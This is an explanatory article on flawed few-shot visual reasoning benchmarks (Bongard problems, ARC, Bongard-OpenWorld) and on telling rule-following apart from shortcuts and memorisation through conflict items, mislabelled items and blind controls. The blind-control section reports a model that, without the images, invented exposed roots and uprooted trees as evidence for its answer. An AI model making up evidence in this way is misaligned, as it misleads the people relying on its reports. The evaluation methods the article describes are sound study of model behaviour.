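# Shortcuts and memorisation as explanations for high accuracy on flawed few-shot visual tasks

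## Few-shot visual rule tasks and how they can be flawed

A few-shot visual task is a puzzle in which a solver infers a rule from a handful of example images or grids and applies it to a new case. Such puzzles have long been used in human intelligence tests. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took them up because people learn new visual concepts from very few examples, whereas image-recognition systems traditionally needed thousands of labelled pictures. They usually report a model's accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. Accuracy is hard to interpret, partly because a model can reach a right answer in more than one way and partly because some of the puzzles contain mistakes.

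### One Bongard problem and one grid puzzle

The Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred visual puzzles in the 1960s to show how far machines lagged behind human vision. Each Bongard problem consists of twelve drawings, six that follow a rule and six that do not. The drawings have no sequence, and each is a separate example. In Problem 7, an easy one, the figures on one side are taller than they are wide, and those on the other side are wider than they are tall, according to a listing on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. The six counterexamples may simply lack the concept or, according to *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), may share a different one, as they do in Problem 7.

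The best-known grid puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and a single rule turns every input grid into its output. The solver studies the examples and then has to draw the output for a new input. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) gives a puzzle in which a grey line divides each input grid into two halves. The output keeps both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they differ.

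Both puzzles have the same parts. The support set is the labelled examples, which are the twelve drawings in problem 7 and the input-output pairs in the grid puzzle. The query is the new image or grid. The intended rule is the one the designer had in mind, and an unintended rule is any other rule that fits the examples.

Few-shot visual rule tasks differ in the kind of answer they require. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, distinguish between describing the answer in words, choosing it from a limited set and generating a missing image. Bongard's problems required the solver to describe the rule. Most later Bongard datasets only require the solver to classify a query as following the rule or not, which Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023), in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, call a simplified version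 of the task. This makes scores harder to interpret, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no query is right half the time, and a right answer does not show which rule, if any, the model used. Lucky guesses are much rarer in grid puzzles, where the solver must produce the whole output, but the solver still does not have to state a rule.

### The main datasets

Bongard's hundred problems are too few to train a modern system, so later groups built larger collections of similar problems. Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *BONGARD-LOGO*, used short drawing programs in the language LOGO to generate 12,000 problems. The rule is based on an exact sequence of pen strokes in 3,600 of them, on categories of shape (such as a fan together with a trapezoid) in 4,000, and on abstract attributes such as convexity in 4,400.

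*Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) replaces drawings with photographs of human-object interactions, such as riding a bicycle. It has about 53,000 problems built around 242 interactions. The same photograph can count as positive in one problem and negative in another, so a solver must consult the support set to label it correctly in both. *Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also uses photographs but has no fixed list of concepts. Its concepts are phrases taken from web captions or written by annotators, and its images come from online searches for those concepts. It has about 1,010 problems with two queries each, on concepts as different as "animals are running" and "a building in US capital".

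Chollet's original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 tasks. He published 800 and kept 200 as a hidden test. The tasks assume only elementary knowledge of objects, numbers and geometry. ConceptARC, by Moskvichev and colleagues, is smaller and organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten handmade tasks with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 queries.

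### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Problem 7 also helps distinguish several terms that writers on this subject often treat as the same. Suppose a program turns it into a large test by drawing hundreds of tall and wide figures, and happens to draw the tall ones with thicker lines. Line thickness then has a spurious correlation with the right answer, because it goes with the answer throughout the test but is not part of the rule. This correlation is also an artefact, a regularity that the dataset's construction introduced and that gives away answers. Spurious correlations can also arise without such an accident. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows, which mostly appear on grass in photographs because that is where they mostly stand.

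A model that sorts the figures by thickness takes a shortcut. It relies on the spurious correlation, so it fails on a tall figure drawn with a thin pen. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

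A model that relies on memorisation may recognise problem 7, recall "taller than wide" from its training and answer without inferring anything from the twelve drawings. Websites such as the *Index of Bongard Problems* link to written solutions and list the concepts that appear in them. If a model's training data includes such pages, or close copies of the puzzles, this is called contamination. Contamination makes memorisation possible but does not prove it, because a model that has seen a puzzle before may still work it out afresh. Drawing the figures with a thin pen exposes the thickness shortcut but not memorisation, because a model that recalls "taller than wide" will sort thin-lined figures correctly too. A model can also memorise what is common in a format rather than a particular puzzle, as when it tries size, shape and number first because Bongard problems often depend on them.

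### Four kinds of flaw

Many puzzles are flawed, and the simplest flaw is a wrong label, which misleads a solver about the rule. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, found several wrong labels in Bongard-OpenWorld while examining the failures of their own method. In Task 47, whose rule is "tomato dishes", one of the negative examples is plainly a tomato dish. In Task 23, whose rule is "wooden floor living room", two of the positive examples show a dining area and a staircase.

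A wrong label on a query image penalises a solver that has found the rule. In Task 76, the support set separates gift boxes with pink ribbons from those with other ribbons, but both query images show white ribbons, and one is labelled "positive". A solver that applies the rule calls both negative and scores one out of two. A model that scores two out of two must have been lucky or used something other than the rule. Wüst and colleagues warn that high accuracy on this task may reflect spurious correlations.

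Another flaw is a support set that fits a rival rule about as simple as the intended one. More convoluted rivals always exist, since "is one of these six pictures" fits any support set. Contributors to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems (OEBP) treat a solution as unambiguous when it is the least convoluted option by a large margin. The OEBP's style guide describes a draft that failed this test. The intended rule was that a shape can be tiled with smaller copies of itself, but a reader noticed that the same shapes could also form a parallelogram with copies of themselves. Adding one counterexample ruled out the second rule. *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) treats the puzzles as communication through carefully chosen examples, and says that leaving out a single drawing can make the intended concept ambiguous.

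Photographs make this harder to control, because each one contains so much besides the concept. The method of Wüst and colleagues writes candidate rules as small programs and runs them on the images. For the Bongard-HOI rule "carry surfboard", it produced a program that checked only for the action "holding", not for a surfboard. According to the paper's appendix, this program sorted all the support images correctly, though the main text gives 96% for a support set of 20. With 100 examples, the method found rules that included the surfboard. Checking only for "holding" should rarely cause a wrong answer in the benchmark, since the other images in the problem also show people with surfboards.

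A query can have no answer even when the rule is clear. Problem 7 separates shapes that are taller than wide from shapes that are wider than tall. A square is neither, and according to the problem's listing, such shapes would be ambiguous. Fairbanks made a Bongard problem about this defect, *BP855*. Each image shows a miniature Bongard problem with an extra object beneath it, and the solver has to notice whether the miniature problem determines where the object belongs. A query can also be ambiguous because two rules fit the examples but give different answers for the query. If the two halves matched in every example pair of the grid puzzle above, "copy the grid" would fit as well as the intended rule, and nobody could say what to do with a query whose halves differ.

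The remaining flaw is that a solver can answer some items without the rule, or with only part of it. Wu and colleagues point out that if the rule is "animals are running" and the negative images contain no animals, a model need only recognise animals. They and Jiang and colleagues therefore chose hard negatives, images that share much of the content of the positive ones. In Bongard-HOI, for instance, the negatives show the same type of object with a different action. In multiple-choice puzzles, the answer options can also leak information. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the example of RAVEN, a set of matrix puzzles with biased answer options. A model called CoPINet solved RAVEN almost perfectly but did much worse on I-RAVEN, a version with the bias removed. *ASTERISM* (2026), an audit of 19 multi-image benchmarks, gives separate verdicts for items that need only the text and items that need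 only one image.

### How common the flaws are

Nobody appears to have published the share of wrong or ambiguous items in Bongard-LOGO, Bongard-HOI or Bongard-OpenWorld. Wüst and colleagues report "numerous annotation errors" in Bongard-OpenWorld, whose test set has 200 problems, but they document them in four tasks and give no total. Those errors remained after a round of manual correction by Wu and colleagues.

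The way Bongard-OpenWorld's problems were kept difficult may have introduced errors. Wu and colleagues chose as the positive query the candidate image furthest from the average positive example, as measured by the image-recognition model CLIP. An image that does not follow the rule is also likely to be far from that average. This could explain the white ribbon in Task 76 and the positive query in Task 92, which shows Hindu deities under a rule about statues of Buddha. This is a conjecture, but selecting for difficulty has coincided with bad labels elsewhere. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that image classifiers get wrong, have a wrong label.

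Two published figures bear on label quality in Bongard-HOI, but neither is an error rate. Jiang and colleagues showed each test problem to three people and discarded the roughly 2.5% on which all three disagreed with the official label. This filter would miss most problems with no clear answer, because three people guessing independently would all disagree with the label only one time in eight. Raghuraman and colleagues later reported many incorrect labels in the public dataset, including its test set. They cleaned the training set by hand and kept 2,196 of 23,041 problems, but they also capped the number of problems at 100 per interaction to balance the set and dropped problems in which the object was merely hard to see.

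*Bongard-RWR+* (2025), a dataset that recasts Bongard's abstract concepts as realistic images, comes closest to measuring ambiguity. Two experts independently assigned each generated image to the left side, the right side or neither. They agreed on 77.3% of the images and chose opposite sides for 5.0%. They then resolved their disagreements by discussion, so these figures show how difficult the images were to sort, not how many errors remain. Bongard-LOGO probably has the cleanest labels of these datasets because a program generates its shapes, but its support sets could still be ambiguous.

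Even an accurate count of flawed items might not apply to the next study. Bongard-OpenWorld supplies web addresses for its images, and some no longer work. In *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026), only 44 of the 200 test problems still had all fourteen images usable. The proportion of flawed items in those 44 could be quite different from the proportion in the full 200.

### Performance and competence

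Psychologists have faced a similar problem when testing animals. Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by the colours of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and their ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour. They had shown excellent performance (their observed score) without the competence (the underlying ability) that the test was supposed to measure.

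Flawed puzzles can lower the score of a model that has the rule, through wrong labels, or raise the score of a model that lacks it, through items that can be solved without it. Flaws may also change which system scores highest. The method of Wüst and colleagues achieved the best result on four of five datasets. On the fifth, Bongard-OpenWorld, it scored 67.5%, against 68.5% for a model that they prompted directly. They blame the labels, arguing that loosely worded rules tolerate contradictory examples better than strict programs do. This explanation is plausible but also convenient for them, and confirming it would require a rerun on corrected labels.

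A model can score highly on a set of few-shot visual tasks that includes flawed ones by inferring the intended rule, following a cue that happens to track the answer, or recalling something from its training. Accuracy alone does not show which of these the model did, so we need to ask what other evidence could.

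## Why a high score fits more than one explanation

Suppose two solvers take the enlarged version of Problem 7, in which the tall figures happen to have thicker lines. One compares each figure's height with its width, and the other looks only at line thickness. They give the same answer for every figure, so they get the same score. Another thousand figures drawn the same way would not distinguish them. A longer test measures accuracy more precisely, but it can distinguish two solvers only if they answer some items differently.

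*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for a high benchmark score to indicate broader generalisation: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the intended concepts. The score alone does not show whether either condition is met. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about tests of machine intelligence in general.

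### Different rules that fit the same examples

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network could learn to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. It could also learn to give those answers only when the pixel is red, and to swap them when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training photograph, and a network can represent them about equally easily, but they give opposite answers for every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

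This is a modern version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1946 puzzle. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues give, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every green emerald anyone has seen so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The obvious reason to prefer "green" is that it is simpler, but Goodman argued that this depends on one's vocabulary, since people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a complicated phrase to express "green".

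Aaronson and colleagues suggest preferring rules that depend on few features. The swapping rule uses both the animal and the pixel, so they would prefer the rule that uses only the animal. This preference does not help with Problem 7, because the ratio of height to width and line thickness are each one feature. They also prove that a rule with few features will carry over to new data, provided that the rule fits enough training examples and the new data resemble the training data in every feature that either the true rule or the learned rule uses. This guarantee no longer covers a rule based on thickness if the new tall figures have thin lines.

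The theorem requires roughly (d + k log n)/ε examples, where n is the number of available features, k is the number that the rule may use, d measures how flexible the rules are, and ε is the acceptable error rate. A Bongard problem has only twelve examples. If a feature is unrelated to the rule and appears in each drawing with a probability of one half, the chance that it separates the two sides perfectly is 2 in 4,096, or 1 in 2,048. If a system can draw on 10,000 independent features of this kind, about five of them will, on average, separate the sides by accident.

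*Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* describes a similar case. The intended rule of Problem 71 is that some figures lie inside figures that are themselves inside others. A standard classification algorithm separated the twelve drawings using small, incidental differences in the figures' perimeters instead of this rule.

Larger training sets do not remove the problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7%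 and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The copies are an imperfect example of solvers that agree on everything, since two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs on average, but they show that networks with nearly equal scores can have learned different things.

### The strength of the evidence

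A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the rule follower and the cue follower each get 95% of the ordinary items right, because both occasionally misjudge a drawing. The ratio is then 0.95/0.95 for a right answer and 0.05/0.05 for a wrong one, so it is 1 in both cases. If the errors are independent, the ratio for a whole test is the product of the ratios for its items. A score of 950 out of 1,000 therefore also has a ratio of 1 and does not favour the rule over the cue, although it is strong evidence against guessing.

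The calculation changes with conflict items, on which the rule and the cue give different answers. A tall figure with thin lines is a conflict item for Problem 7. The rule follower gets it right with a probability of 0.95 and the cue follower with a probability of 0.05, so each right answer multiplies the ratio by 19 and each wrong answer divides it by 19. If a solver gets four out of five conflict items right, the ratio is:

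(0.95⁴ × 0.05) / (0.05⁴ × 0.95) = 19³ = 6,859

Five conflict items thus provide evidence that a thousand ordinary items cannot. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds of the two explanations gives the updated odds. Someone who initially thought the cue 100 times more likely than the rule would now favour the rule by about 69 to 1. The ratio of 6,859 is too high if the five items share something else, such as a second cue that gives the right answer on all of them.

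The ratio also compares only two explanations. Consider a solver that uses the rule on a random half of the items and the cue on the other half. It still gets 95% of the ordinary items right, but only half of the conflict items. Four right answers out of five favour the pure rule follower over this mixed solver by only 1.3 to 1. With 19 right answers out of 20, the ratio would be almost 20,000 to 1. A solver that had memorised the conflict items would also get them right, so correct answers on them are not evidence against memorisation, however many there are. The conclusion therefore depends on which explanations a researcher compares and what each one predicts. *Position* (2025) similarly calls for treating benchmark evaluation as an inference that rests on explicit assumptions about capability.

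### How shortcuts pass a benchmark

In their 2020 paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues explain why an ordinary benchmark rarely shows whether a model has learned the intended rule or a cue that correlates with the answer. Researchers usually collect one set of images and split it at random into training and test sets, so any cue that predicts the answer in the training images also predicts it in the test images.

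Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules (procedures that turn an image into an answer) by the tests they pass. Many rules fail even on the training images. In the stars-and-moons example, "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" is useless because both shapes contain white pixels. Other rules overfit, meaning that they fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source. Shortcuts and the intended rule both pass this second test, so both get high scores on benchmarks. Only the intended rule still works when the images differ systematically from those in training.

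A network can pass the ordinary test for telling stars from moons with at least three rules. It can go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Varying the sizes at random would rule out counting pixels, but a network that went by position would still do well. A new test rules out only the cues it varies, so passing it does not show that a model uses the intended rule.

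Memorisation normally fails at the second stage of this scheme, because a stored answer does not help with a new image. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval that typically survives only small changes to the surface of an item. With contamination, the test images are no longer new to the model, so a model that has only stored the answers passes, as do models that use a shortcut or the rule.

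Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two causes: data that contain a cue, and training that rewards any feature that gets the answers right. One network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. The network's design also matters. The small network that sorted stars and moons by position was fully connected. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut because it processes all parts of an image in the same way.

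D'Amour and colleagues add that networks that differ only in their random seed can rely on different shortcuts. Finding a cue in a dataset therefore does not show that a particular model uses it.

The account needs some adjustment for few-shot visual tasks, because it mainly describes networks that train on thousands of images from the same source as the test. A general-purpose model may see a Bongard problem for the first time in its prompt, without any training on that dataset. It can't then have learned that tall figures have thick lines throughout a benchmark, but it could still pick up the difference in thickness from the twelve drawings in the prompt.

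Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). Some, including Geirhos and colleagues, define it as a feature that works on similar data but fails when the data change. Others define it as a feature with no causal link to the label, or as one that small adversarial changes to the image can disrupt. Line thickness in Problem 7 is a shortcut by the first two definitions but probably not by the last, because a clearly visible difference in thickness is hard to disrupt. Definitions of spurious correlation also vary. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises one for leaving out correlations with a coefficient of one, where the rule and the cue agree on every item.

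Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers not to credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. They adapted this from Morgan's Canon, a principle of caution in animal psychology. The advice concerns the prior odds and leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so it cannot show that a model took a shortcut, but it is a sensible default when a test contains no conflict items. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against the opposite error of treating failure on a single test as proof that a capacity is absent. A model may fail, for instance, only because it cannot answer in the required format.

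### Scores that are too high for the rule

When some labels are wrong, a high score can be evidence that a solver isn't following the rule. If 100 of a test's 1,000 two-way items are mislabelled, a solver that follows the rule perfectly disagrees with all 100 wrong labels and scores 90%. A solver that scores 97% has matched 970 labels. Only 900 labels are correct, so it must have matched at least 70 wrong ones.

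On the 100 mislabelled items, a perfect rule follower should match none of the labels, a guesser about 50, and a solver that has memorised the labels all 100. Luck is unlikely to explain 70 matches, because a guesser would get that many only about once in 25,000 attempts. An imperfect rule follower would not reach 97% either. If it applies the rule correctly 95% of the time, it matches 855 of the 900 correct labels and, by mistake, 5 of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 86%.

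A solver that follows a cue could match anywhere from none to all of the wrong labels. Suppose the program that drew Problem 7's figures chose line thickness according to the recorded label. A wide figure labelled "tall" would then have thick lines, and a solver that went by thickness would match the wrong label. If the program instead chose thickness according to the figure's actual shape, the same solver would match none of the wrong labels. The rule alone therefore cannot explain a score of 97%, but the rest could be due to either a shortcut or memorisation.

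A score below the ceiling of 90% is harder to interpret. A solver that scores 88% may have matched 880 correct labels and no wrong ones, or 780 correct labels and all 100 wrong ones. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the mislabelled items separately.

An example from programming is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model's code has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. Reviewers found that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, below that ceiling, so the total alone would not have given reason to suspect a problem.

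OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and linked it to a particular version of Django, the software in question. Guessing is a much weaker explanation here than on a question with two possible answers, because a model is unlikely to produce an unmentioned name by chance. OpenAI treats the case as a sign of contamination, but the model could have learned the name from Django's public release notes without having seen the benchmark problem.

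The argument also depends on an accurate count of wrong labels. If only 50 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, a score of 97% would require just 20 matches with wrong labels, and if 30 or fewer were wrong, it would require none. Such counts can be very uncertain. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and had people check them. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, and about 6% for ImageNet. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged, they found problems with 16%, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of these extra cases fitted both the given label and another one. A model that knows the categories could still match the given label there, so these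 cases do not limit its score as plainly wrong labels do.

### Items that the examples do not settle

Now suppose all the labels follow the designer's rule, but in 100 items the support set fits two equally good rules that give opposite answers for the query. A solver that infers rules from the examples has no basis for choosing between them. If it chooses at random, it should match about 50 of those 100 labels and score 95% overall. The table compares how many labels each solver should match in the two cases.

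| Solver | 100 items with wrong labels | 100 items that the examples do not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the rule from the examples | 0 | 50 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 |
| Has memorised the labels | 100 | 100 |
| Follows a cue | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

A score of 97% now requires 70 matches where chance would give 50. This seems as unlikely as before if the solver chooses at random for each item separately, but in practice solvers have consistent preferences. If the two possible rules are always about shape and size, and the designer always meant shape, a solver that prefers shape will match all 100 labels without having seen any of them. Matches on unsettled items are therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than matches on wrong labels. They are stronger evidence when no reasonable preference favours either label, as with a perfect square in Problem 7.

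### Other reasons for matching a wrong label

One objection is that a "wrong" label may follow another valid rule. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a hand inspection of benchmark items that a statistical method had flagged as mislabelled. Some had no stable best answer, for example because the answer depended on a convention. Some of Bongard's own problems also allow more than one rule. In *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, a program preferred a shorter, unintended rule on 4 of 39 problems, and on two of these the rule was arguably as valid as Bongard's. In Problem 27, Bongard's rule is that the drawings on the right have more outlined figures than solid ones. The program's rule was that they have more outlined figures than circles. If a label followed the program's rule, an auditor who had only Bongard's in mind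 might call it an error.

This objection can explain individual matches much better than it does 70 matches across unrelated problems. The solver would have to prefer the rival rule only on the problems where the label follows it, and the intended rule everywhere else. Auditors can also check the objection directly by looking for a simple rule that fits both the support set and the disputed label.

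A more serious objection is that a model may make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the images. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on photographs whose labels they had corrected. The models that best matched the original, wrong labels tended to do worst on the corrected ones. NASNet-large fell from 1st place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to 1st. The models had not trained on these photographs, so they cannot have memorised the labels. Most labelling errors are systematic (people are more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player"), so the models had probably learned the labellers' habits.

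The same could happen in a few-shot visual task. For example, an annotator and a model might both mistake the Hindu deities in Task 92 of Bongard-OpenWorld for statues of Buddha. To test this objection, one could divide the wrong labels into understandable confusions and arbitrary slips, such as two accidentally swapped labels. A model that shares the annotators' confusions should match only the understandable errors, whereas a model that has memorised the labels should match both kinds.

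Solvers may also mix strategies. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (Radha and Goktas, 2025) tested how the position of the answers affected language models on multiple-choice reasoning questions, and concluded that apparent success often came from a combination of memorisation and pattern matching. In the example of the 1,000 items, matching 70 wrong labels does not show that a solver lacks the rule. It may have memorised a random 700 items and applied the rule perfectly to the other 300, and so scored 97%. A solver with no rule at all could reach the same score by memorising 940 items and guessing on the other 60.

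The mislabelled items also help to separate these two solvers. The one that has the rule should match about 70 of the wrong labels, and the one without it about 97. But a model that has the rule for one purpose may not have it for another. For example, it may explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, which researchers call Potemkin understanding.

### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

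Inferring an unintended rule is not a logical error if the rule fits every example. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to state their rules for ConceptARC puzzles. The researchers put unintended rules that fit the examples in a separate category and state that they do not consider these rules incorrect.

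Two of their puzzles show that such a rule can give either a right or a wrong answer. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the middle colour of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the least frequent numbers and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In the other, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked the objects by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong output for the query.

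Whether these rules count as mistakes depends partly on the test's conventions. ARC-style puzzles come with the assumption that a simple combination of basic ideas about objects, number and space is better than a complex one. Gemini's rule is a poor answer by that standard, but Goodman's point about vocabulary applies here too, because numerical order may be as natural to a model that reads grids as numbers as "top" and "bottom" are to a person who sees a picture. Bongard problems have a similar convention. If the drawings are a message from the designer, a solver that finds a rule other than the intended one has misunderstood the message, even if its rule fits all twelve drawings.

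Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that whether a useful feature is an artefact also depends on the purpose of the investigation. He uses "artefact" to mean a by-product of how an image or signal was processed. A lens flare in a photograph gives real information about where the light comes from, but most photographers regard it as a defect. The director of a *Star Trek* film, however, added flares on purpose as part of the picture. Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature merely because people cannot perceive it. Some birds, for example, see real colour differences in plumage that are invisible to humans.

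*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) proposes judging competence by whether a method is robust and general, regardless of whether it resembles human thinking. A network that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition, even if no person would add that way. Gemini's rule does badly by this standard too, because giving the colours different numbers could change which objects it removes, although the puzzle would look the same to a person.

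## Tests that remove the information the rule needs

A blind control reruns a test with the images or examples hidden and everything else unchanged. A model cannot infer a rule from examples it has not seen, so if it still answers correctly, it must be finding the answers in some other way. The part of the test that is hidden determines both what the control can expose and what score would be expected by chance.

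| Hidden part | What a high score would expose | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All images | Answers that follow from the wording, or that are common throughout the test | The score for always giving the commonest answer |
| The support set | Answers that the query alone gives away | The score for the commonest label, which is 50% on a balanced yes-no test |
| All images but one | Answers that a single image gives away | The score with no images |
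| The question | An option that suits the image better than the others do | One divided by the number of options |
| Everything except the answer options | An option that stands out from the rest | One divided by the number of options |

### Hiding all the images

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about things a viewer infers from photographs and video clips rather than sees, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. These are not few-shot tasks, but the control, which withholds the photographs and clips, works in the same way. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%.

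GPT-6 Astra tried each question three times without the images and scored 6.6%, or about 103 correct attempts. It got 67 questions right at least once, but only four right every time. This result is much closer to random guessing than to what would happen if the wording gave answers away. In that case, the model should have succeeded on the same questions each time, and about 34 questions would account for all 103 correct attempts. If it had instead guessed at random on 77 questions with two possible answers, it would have got about 67 right at least once and about ten right every time. One question, for example, asks whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. The model correctly answered "behind" on its first attempt and then changed its answer on the other two.

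A few questions contain strong hints. One asks what created the "muddy channel" that "rescue workers" are clearing. The model correctly suggested a flash flood, but invented exposed roots and uprooted trees as evidence. The prompt for the blind run included instructions not to guess and to admit when information was lacking. This may have lowered the model's score, because a model that always answers should get about half of the two-way questions right.

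A model guessing without images may give the same answer to every question, so its score depends on how common that answer is. In a 2026 test of 3D reasoning, models judged whether an object made of blocks had a column above a certain height. Without the images, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B always gave the more common answer and scored 77%, while Google's Gemma4-31B always gave the other answer and scored 23%. Neither model had seen the objects, so the 54-point difference does not measure their ability. The fair baseline for this task is the 77% that comes from always giving the more common answer, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing.

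The order of the answer options can matter even more. In another part of the same test, the models chose the number of blocks from five options, and the right number was always the third. Without images, Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and scored 100%. Random guessing would score about 20%, but when the right answer never moves, a solver that always chooses the same position scores either 0% or 100%. Shuffling the options would give any such solver about 20%.

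Blind scores can also fall below chance. *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of four short chains of events fitted a photograph and made causal sense. Without the photographs, four models scored between 11.6% and 17.3% on the single-step version of this task and people scored 24.7%, while random guessing would score 25%. The image part of the benchmark has about 5,600 items, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the models' low scores.

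If the models answered every question, the wording must have drawn them towards the wrong options, so it still carried information about the right one. GPT-5 scored 14.6%, so for 85.4% of the questions the right answer was one of the three options it did not choose. Choosing at random among those three would score 28.5%, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. The models may instead have declined to answer some questions, so a blind control should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

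### Hiding the support set or the question

Hiding a Bongard problem's support set but keeping the query is a more useful control than hiding every image, which would leave only a standard instruction. In Problem 7, the solver would see one tall figure and have to say which side it belongs to without having seen either side, so it should be right half the time.

A solver can beat 50% without the support set if a query's appearance is correlated with its label. Bongard-HOI reduces this risk by reusing photographs with different labels, but reuse removes the risk only if every photograph is positive as often as it is negative. If a photograph is the query in ten problems and is positive in eight of them, a solver that always calls it positive is right on 80% of those problems. The best possible score without the support set is the share of each photograph's more common label, averaged over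 all queries.

Random guessing is a poor baseline for grid puzzles. There are a billion ways to fill a three-by-three grid with ten colours, so a random guess would almost never be right, but a solver can try an obvious operation. In the ConceptARC puzzle with the grey dividing line, copying the input gives the right output whenever the two halves match. When researchers remove the examples, they should therefore compare the model's score with the score for copying every input, or for whichever simple operation works best.

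Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe visual analogy puzzles designed to make the examples necessary. One row of images demonstrates a relation, and the solver has to complete a second row with the same relation by choosing from four images. In the easier version, the wrong options look as if they belong in the second row but complete no pattern, so a solver can ignore the first row and choose the only option that does. In the harder version, the wrong options also complete patterns, but not the one in the first row, so hiding that row should reduce a solver's score to about 25%.

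When each image comes with its own question, the question specifies what the solver should look for, much as a support set does. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from a test of Polish culture and language but kept the images and answer options. Six model configurations still scored between 39.5% and 56.0% on the multiple-choice items, only 5 to 17 percentage points less than with the questions.

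Kołos and colleagues give a random baseline of 0.38% for these items. They rotated the order of the options and counted an item as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation. With four options, someone who guesses at random in each rotation gets about one item in 256 (4⁴) right. But a solver that always picks the longest option gives the same answer in every rotation, and it is right about a quarter of the time if length is unrelated to correctness. A quarter is therefore a better baseline for a solver with consistent habits, and the scores without questions are still well above it.

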